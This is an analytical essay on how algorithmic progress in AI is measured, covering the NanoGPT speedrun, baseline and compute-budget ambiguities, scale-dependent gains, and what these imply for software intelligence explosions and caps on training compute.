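According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, progress at small scales has been far slower than earlier estimates implied. At 10^16 FLOP, progress could be as little as 20x, less than the 32x that hardware would gain in ten years if it doubled every two years.

The speedrun seems to contradict this. Its starting run used at most about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, even if the chips ran at peak speed. That is tiny for 2024, yet contestants then improved on that run by nearly 7x a year.

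But two years is too short a period for much of that gain, because the starting code reproduced a 2019 model and contestants could begin by adding methods that other researchers had published since, such as rotary position encoding. Progress was fastest early on. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record fell to three minutes by January 2025 and then barely moved until July. A gain of 31x over the seven years since GPT-2 is 1.6x a year, the rate Gundlach gives for progress with data and model size held constant.

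After the rough adjustment for hardware, the nanochat record suggests progress of 1.7x to 1.9x a year. Both GPT-2 targets therefore imply less than 2x a year, compared with the roughly 3x that Ho and colleagues estimated from published models. This fits the claim that progress has been slower at small scales. The unadjusted 700x would have suggested otherwise, because it works out at 2.5x a year, which matches the rate Cunningham and colleagues cite for the frontier.

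The speedrun fits less well with the size of the gains that Gundlach's team measured in small models. When the team undid four later changes to the transformer at once, efficiency fell by only 1.33x. Contestants found a 31x gain, even though GPT-2 was already a transformer. Some of this gain came from methods developed after the team's study ends in 2023, such as the Muon optimiser. Some of it may not carry over to other models. METR thinks training a model with 124 million parameters probably differs a lot from training one with over 100 billion, and Gundlach says the contest suffers from benchmark hacking.

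Still, the 77 records improved the time by less than 5% each on average, and a study of a few well-known innovations would miss most gains of that size. Small models have probably gained more than the team's experiments show, but less than large models.

The contest has a second track, which starts from a 350-million-parameter model and has a target loss of 2.92. Testing the same changes on both tracks would show whether gains among transformers depend on scale, at least over this narrow range.

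### The same models against different baselines

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, which share one design but are trained with increasing compute, against two baselines. Their compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, stays at 2x (0% growth a year).

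Both rates are correct. The LSTM's curve is shallower than the new models' curve, so its disadvantage grows with compute, and the entire 63% measured against it comes from growth in compute. The rate measured against the dense transformer is 0% because its curve is parallel to that of the new models. This assumes that mixture-of-experts designs give a constant 2x gain, and the rate would be above zero if that gain grew with compute.

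A more recent baseline doesn't always give a lower rate. By the team's allocation formula, the best division of compute between parameters and data needs 3.4x less compute than the 2020 Kaplan rule at 10^22 FLOP and 18x less at 10^24. If compute grows 4x a year, it increases a hundredfold in 3.3 years, so this advantage grows by about 65% a year. Measured against a transformer that follows the Kaplan rule, progress would look about as fast as it does against an LSTM.

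Economists measuring inflation face a similar difficulty, called the index-number problem, in which the same price changes give different inflation rates depending on the basket of goods used. Suppose bread costs $1 and a phone $100, and a household buys 100 loaves and one phone for $200. Some years later bread costs $2 and a phone $50, and the household buys 50 loaves and four phones for $300. Measured by the original basket, which would now cost $250, prices have risen by 25%. Measured by the new basket, which would have cost $450 at the old prices, they have fallen by a third.

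The closest parallel is the cost-of-living index, which compares how much a household must spend at old and new prices to reach a given standard of living. The index depends on which standard of living we choose, unless rich and poor households divide their budgets between goods in the same proportions. In AI, methods are analogous to prices, compute to spending, and the loss to the standard of living. The multiplicative form corresponds to the special case in which the index is the same at every standard of living.

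The parallel is limited in practice because one side of the AI comparison is always an extrapolation. Nobody has trained an LSTM to the loss of a recent frontier model. Statisticians, by contrast, can observe both baskets because people bought them, and they often average the two results.

### Whose compute budget

Even for a fixed pair of methods, a gain "at 10^22 FLOP" is ambiguous, because the two methods need different amounts of compute to reach the same loss and the figure could refer to either one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* fits reducible loss as 86.2 × C^(−0.093) for the modern transformer and 39.7 × C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is compute. The calculation below uses these fits but is not in the paper. It assigns 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the paper's figure for a notable model in 2023, first to the LSTM and then to the transformer.

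| | LSTM has the 2023 budget | Transformer has the 2023 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss that both reach | 1.31 | 0.76 |
| LSTM compute | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Transformer compute | 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Compute-equivalent gain | about 360x | about 3,600x |

The paper rounds the exponents to three decimal places, so the smaller gain could be anywhere from about 220x to 610x, and the larger from about 1,600x to 8,200x. The ranges don't overlap, so rounding can't explain the difference.

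The smaller figure is the compute saving for a developer who would otherwise train an LSTM on a 2023 compute budget. The larger figure is the extra compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained on that budget. Since the leading models of 2023 were transformers, the larger figure is the relevant one for explaining how they became so capable.

The paper's formal definition uses the older method's compute budget, but its main result seems to use the newer method's. It reports a gain of about 1,300x from the two scale-dependent changes, which together replace the LSTM with an older transformer that uses the best allocation. For the same changes, the published fits give a gain of about 1,400x at the transformer's budget, but only about 230x at the LSTM's.

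The yearly rate is ambiguous in the same way. The paper cites a trend of compute growing 4.1x a year for notable models. At that rate, the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows by 48% a year if we follow the LSTM's budget and by 73% if we follow the transformer's. The published 63% lies between them, probably because it is based on a slightly different compute trend.

We can't simply multiply gains measured at the same compute budget to get the total gain. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the fitted gain is about 1,400x for the older transformer over the LSTM and about 2x for the modern transformer over the older one. Their product is about 2,800x, but comparing the modern transformer directly with the LSTM gives 3,600x. The results differ because the older transformer needs twice the compute to match the modern one, and at that larger budget its gain over the LSTM is nearly 1,800x.

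An early estimate of effective compute also combines figures from different compute budgets. Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold increase in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency, which gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They had measured the efficiency gain by matching AlexNet's performance, so they had to assume that the same gain applied to the far larger runs of 2018. They describe the estimate as speculative and think that 25-fold is more likely too low than too high.

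### Improvements that do not compound

A related objection is that many improvements help only models of about the size and kind that developers are training at the time. One commentator compares these gains to those of a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after. The farm has not increased its total fruit harvest a thousandfold. If yearly gains in AI are like this, multiplying them over a decade greatly overstates progress.

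Data filtering may stop helping at large compute budgets. Post-training data can raise a small model's score on a popular benchmark without improving the skills that developers care about a few years later. For methods that still apply, the commentator prefers to train old and new versions under the same conditions. The paper that introduced the Mamba architecture includes one such comparison, and he reads it as showing that improvements to the dense transformer over its first six years add up to about 5x. That is only 1.3x a year, although it excludes mixture-of-experts designs.

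The best-known innovations have lasted. Transformers still beat LSTMs, and the Chinchilla rule still beats the Kaplan rule. Ho and colleagues' direct comparisons with GPT-2 and Gopher also show gains accumulating over more than a year. These comparisons use old targets, however, so they don't answer the objection. They show that reproducing GPT-2 now takes less compute, but not how much the same methods contribute to a current frontier model.

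The objection is strongest for data selection and benchmark-specific tricks, and weakest for architecture. For the transformer, the error is in the opposite direction, because tests on small models underestimate its gain. Multiplying yearly gains is safe only for improvements whose effect someone has checked at the final scale.

### What a claim about progress has to specify

The choice of rate directly affects forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to AI research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Assuming both grow 3x a year, they get a return of 1. If efficiency instead grew 2.5x a year, the rate they cite for frontier-scale training, the return would be 0.83. With their 1.5x for small-scale training, it would be 0.37. Measuring research effort also raises an index-number problem, because it combines researchers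 and several kinds of compute, weighted by spending. They point out that no existing price index suits AI research, where compute quickly becomes cheaper and wages don't.

A usable claim about algorithmic progress needs a performance metric and level, a baseline method, an amount of compute, and whether the baseline or the newer method uses that compute. One such claim is that an LSTM would need about 3,600 times as much compute to reach the loss of a modern transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A yearly rate such as "algorithms improve 3x a year" is incomplete without these details, its dates, and whether the target stayed fixed or moved with the compute frontier.

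## What each form predicts if compute growth slows or stops

Steady innovation and a single past switch to a steeper scaling exponent imply the same performance for the best models if training compute keeps growing at its past rate, but different performance if that growth slows.

The table shows how much reducible loss falls each year in the earlier example. The old exponent is 0.10, the new one is 0.15, and efficiency appears to double each year when compute grows 4x a year.

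| Yearly growth in compute | Steady innovation | One past innovation |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 19% | 19% |
| 2x | 13% | 10% |
| None | 7% | 0% |

After ten years with no growth in compute, steady innovation would halve the reducible loss, while in the other case the loss would not change. The steady-innovation column also depends on researchers finding improvements at the same pace without more compute for experiments. They may not, even if every improvement cuts the compute needed by the same factor at all scales.

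### When better algorithms need more compute

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues compare the conventional model with an extreme alternative. The conventional model is

capability = A × C

where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. The alternative is

capability = min(A, C) × C

where min(A, C) is the smaller of the two. Better algorithms raise capability only as long as A is below C. Beyond that point capability equals C², and further algorithmic improvements add nothing until compute rises. The equation compares efficiency directly with compute, which only makes sense in specially chosen units, so it is an illustration and not a law that anyone has fitted to data.

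In the hypothetical case below, compute stays at 100 units for four years while efficiency doubles annually. In year 5, compute rises to 400 and efficiency stays the same.

| Year | Efficiency A | Compute C | A × C | min(A, C) × C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 100 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 400 | 100 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
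| 5 | 400 | 400 | 160,000 | 160,000 |

Capability grows throughout the compute freeze in the conventional model but stalls at 100² after year 2 in the alternative. The algorithms from years 3 and 4 still contribute once compute grows again. When compute quadruples, capability rises 16-fold in the alternative, compared with fourfold in the conventional model.

Historical data would not reveal the problem. An analyst who divides capability by compute gets min(A, C). If compute is the limit and grows 4x a year, capability grows 16x a year, and the analyst attributes the remaining 4x to algorithms, regardless of how fast researchers are inventing new ones.

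If better algorithms steepen the scaling exponent, a compute freeze would have a milder effect. A better method discovered during the freeze would still help immediately, by an amount that depends on the level of compute, and the gains would have no fixed ceiling. But methods already in use would stop gaining value.

### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI systems could keep accelerating AI progress without growth in human labour or training compute. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems do more research, and more research produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if an improvement in algorithms leads, through this loop, to a larger improvement.

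The condition is that the product of three responses exceeds one:

1. The response of algorithmic efficiency to research effort. This is the return to research, which they put at 1.
2. The response of research effort to AI capability, which is the unknown.
3. The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the Rosetta Stone paper's method of combining benchmarks, and set this response at 6.5 points for each natural-log unit of efficiency.

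The unknown response must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. At that rate, a 10% gain in efficiency adds about 0.6 points, which raises research effort by roughly 10% and eventually produces another 10% gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

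The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not conclusively shown any productivity gain for engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think that the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and that overall research productivity rises less than productivity on engineering tasks. But they expect the gain per point to keep increasing as models improve.

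The 15% figure depends heavily on the conventional model. The 6.5 figure comes from regressing ECI on training compute, so it measures the response to algorithms only if the multiplicative form holds. In the alternative model, when compute is the limit, a 1% rise in compute raises capability by 2%, but a 1% rise in efficiency has no effect. An analyst who used the response to compute as the response to efficiency would then find a strong feedback loop where none exists.

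If capability responded half as strongly to algorithms as to compute, the threshold would be 31%. The return to research is also uncertain, because the estimate of 1 comes from a period when compute was growing. With the return of 0.37 implied by small-scale progress, the threshold rises to about 42%. Research effort may also be growing faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in research effort would also lower the estimated return, unless efficiency growth has sped up too.

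All these corrections raise the threshold, so the finding that progress is not yet self-sustaining doesn't depend on the conventional model. A future estimate above 15% would be less conclusive, because the extra algorithmic efficiency might not help much without more compute.

### A forecast that keeps the multiplicative form

Capability can also depend heavily on compute growth without any scale-dependent gains. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, keep the product A × C but assume that compute pays for algorithmic progress. Their measure of capability is METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes half the time. The model has two equations:

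time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1−δ) × E^λ

Here F is an unspecified function, E is the compute spent on experiments, λ measures how strongly discoveries respond to it, and δ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing the second equation by A shows that efficiency's growth rate is proportional to E^λ/A^δ. That ratio is constant only when A^δ grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run

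growth rate of A = (λ/δ) × growth rate of E

If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, effective compute grows at (1 + λ/δ) × g. The time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that the horizon is a power of effective compute. Halving compute's growth rate would therefore halve the horizon's growth rate.

If compute stopped growing, efficiency would keep improving, but its growth rate would keep falling. Suppose λ and δ are both 1, so that their ratio is close to an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI, and efficiency is growing 3x a year when compute stops growing. Efficiency then rises by the same absolute amount each year and reaches 6.5 times its initial level after five years. If it had kept growing 3x a year, it would have reached 243 times that level.

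Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models within each family share algorithms but differ in compute. A single slope fits both families well, with an R² of 0.91 after they allowed for differences in level between families and benchmarks. The R² rises to 0.95 when they correct for how each model divides compute between parameters and data. The slope is 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The line flattens slightly for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive. Both families are modern transformers, so the test can't show whether a major change of architecture alters the slope.

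The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. As a result, systems that complete one-month tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If the slope declines with scale, as the flattening suggests, the delays are longer still, and the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven. Time horizons have grown faster since the paper came out, so the delays are more informative than the calendar dates.

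The model leaves out researchers, whether human or AI, so it rules out a software-driven acceleration by assumption. When Whitfill and colleagues added human labour, halving compute growth lowered horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same equation, a complete freeze would eventually remove about 90% of the growth, as long as companies kept hiring at their past rate. The calculation does not allow AI systems to replace the missing researchers or to make experiments less necessary.

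### Paying for experiments and increasing the value of existing methods

Compute can therefore increase measured algorithmic progress in two ways. Researchers use it to run the experiments that lead to new methods, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. More compute also increases the gain from existing methods, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests for the transformer.

If all compute growth halves, both explanations imply that progress halves. To tell them apart, we would have to observe training and experimental compute growing at different rates. The table shows the long-run growth of capability as a share of its trend. The experiments row uses λ/δ = 0.95, and in the other row we assume that all measured efficiency gains come from past innovations.

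| | Only training compute stops growing | Only experimental compute stops growing | Both stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute pays for experiments | 49% | 51% | Falls towards 0% |
| Compute makes existing methods worth more | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The difference matters because final training runs use only a small part of a company's research compute, about 10% at OpenAI in 2024 according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. A limit on the largest training runs could therefore leave most experiments unaffected.

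The two effects can also occur together. A reader of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* points out that if most breakthroughs bring larger benefits at larger scales, growth in compute has helped sustain the pace of progress. With constant compute, researchers would face more steeply diminishing returns, as well as any shortage of compute for experiments.

Larger training runs may also make good methods easier to recognise. Forethought argues that a method whose advantage grows with compute eventually beats even a well-tuned older method by a wide margin, so finding it takes less skill.

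The models also differ in whether constant compute limits the pace of progress or capability itself. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* models the pace of software progress as a function of research labour and compute, which can only partly substitute for each other. In its example, with a substitution parameter of −0.2, adding researchers without adding compute raises the pace towards a maximum. If labour and compute have equal weight, that maximum is 2^5, or 32 times the initial pace. Capability could still rise indefinitely, and much faster than before. In the min(A, C) model, constant compute limits capability, so faster research only brings developers to the limit sooner.

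### The counterfactual with constant compute

Forethought uses the first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to compare progress on the historical path with progress at constant compute. As training compute grew between 2017 and 2025, efficiency improved by a factor of 21,400, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the same innovations would have improved efficiency by a factor of only 155, doubling it about every 13 months, which is about half as much progress on a logarithmic scale.

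The revised experiments support a figure of this size. Their published fits imply that an LSTM would need about 90 times as much compute to match a modern transformer trained on 10^18 FLOP. Multiplying by the 2x gain that the researchers assume for mixture-of-experts models gives about 180x. Like the original estimate, this one extrapolates both curves beyond the experiments, but much less far than the comparison at the compute frontier does.

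The 13-month doubling time is not a forecast for a compute freeze that begins today. It applies only at 10^18 FLOP, and nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers, which developers have already made and could not repeat. Forethought notes that the doubling time is vastly longer without that switch. With only the 2.6x gain from scale-independent changes, efficiency would have doubled about once every six years. Progress after a freeze would depend on how often developers found new methods about as important as the transformer.

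### Whether researchers would change direction

The counterfactual assumes that researchers would invent the same methods regardless of compute growth. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because compute was growing. A company that expects its next training run to be four times as large has little reason to look for methods that work best on a small compute budget. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for and find different methods.

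Economists call this directed technical change. The supply of each input affects which problems inventors work on, because it changes the reward for solving them. Scarcity makes an input expensive, which encourages inventions that use less of it, while abundance creates a larger market for inventions that use it. Which incentive is stronger depends largely on how easily firms can substitute one input for another. Higher fuel prices, for example, give carmakers a reason to design more efficient engines, so a forecast that assumed invention would continue as before would overstate future fuel use.

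AI researchers may also have missed methods that would be extremely powerful with far more compute, because nobody could test them or profit from them. Cunningham and colleagues use this point to explain why no one already has designs for much more capable systems that need only more chips. By the same reasoning, an AI system that had to improve itself with fixed compute might find better ways to use small training runs, as academic labs do to some extent today.

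The academic example supports the argument only weakly. University researchers have long had small budgets and strong incentives to use them well, yet measured progress at small scale has been slower than at the frontier. But they have had far less money and staff than companies, and the gains in the NanoGPT contest are some evidence that a larger effort might find more. Cunningham and colleagues leave directed technical change out of their calibration and list it as a subject for future work.

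### Consequences for a software-driven acceleration

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems that can do AI research make progress faster and faster without more hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that this is plausible. Part of the reason is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so researchers could run them progressively faster on the same chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates the process with constant compute and estimates a chance of about 60% that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about 20% that at least ten years would.

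Scale-dependent gains weaken this case. The simulation assumes that efficiency could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching limits. If some of those gains require larger training runs, a fixed stock of chips allows less improvement. Experiments would also speed up less than frontier results suggest, because most are much smaller than final training runs and would benefit less from methods that work best at large scale.

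The need to test methods at scale could also slow discovery. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an essay by a member of Sanderson's team, argues that the largest past advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate, and concludes that an explosion driven by software alone is therefore less likely. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* goes further, concluding from the scaling experiments that such an explosion is unlikely or would at least be quite slow.

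The experiments don't establish the stronger conclusion. They measure how much particular past methods gain from scale, but a software explosion depends on how many new methods AI researchers could find for the chips they have. Those chips would also support much larger runs than the 10^18 FLOP in Forethought's counterfactual.

Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms describe how the same evidence could make an explosion more likely. Each level of compute may make new methods useful. If an explosion began after training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP, AI researchers might find many methods that would have been useless at 10^27. The past rate of discovery would then be a poor guide, and progress at constant compute could be faster or slower than before. This possibility is speculative, because nobody has measured how many methods become useful at each scale.

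Epoch AI points out that earlier analyses of software explosions mostly ignored scale dependence, but that some used overly conservative estimates. Correcting both could raise or lower the estimated probability of a software explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues describe one of the few direct measurements, METR's tests of AI agents on the NanoGPT contest. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their performance levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to human contributors lasted longer, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% speed-up. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, and better agents might do more. So far, the contest has produced no evidence that cheap AI labour can keep improving a small model without limit.

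### Consequences for caps on training compute

One draft international agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Barnett describes two ways better algorithms weaken such a cap. Developers might legally train a dangerous model under the cap, so governments would have to lower the cap. Eventually, developers might also train one on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. He concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on AI research if they wanted to restrain progress for more than a few months.

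Forethought argues that scale-dependent gains make a compute cap more effective and research restrictions less necessary. Suppose a dangerous capability requires 10^27 FLOP with current methods, a thousand times the cap. Developers could reach it legally only after the compute requirement had halved about ten times. That would take almost 6 years at one halving every 7 months and almost 11 years at one every 13 months.

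This argument corrects estimates based on pre-training loss, including the 3x a year that the draft agreement assumes. It does not affect reductions that researchers have observed directly, such as the roughly tenfold reduction between two of Alibaba's Qwen models, so a cap could fail much sooner than in 11 years. A cap would also give developers a reason to search for methods that perform well under the limit, as the theory of directed technical change suggests.

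The opposite policy would let training runs grow while governments try to slow algorithmic progress. *AI 2040* proposes this, with the largest runs growing from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035. Forethought thinks scale-dependent gains make algorithmic progress harder to slow, because important methods become more obvious as compute increases. If nobody had invented the transformer, a good implementation today might be perhaps 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM, and even a very poor one might be 100 times as efficient, so developers would be unlikely to overlook the method for long.

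A cap that stops large training runs but allows research to continue also risks a jump in capability if governments later raise it or a developer evades it. In the min(A, C) example, two years of algorithmic progress had no effect during the freeze, and then capability rose 16-fold when compute rose fourfold. Real methods are probably less extreme, but a method with a steeper scaling exponent could similarly look unremarkable under the cap and then produce a much larger gain in the first run above it.
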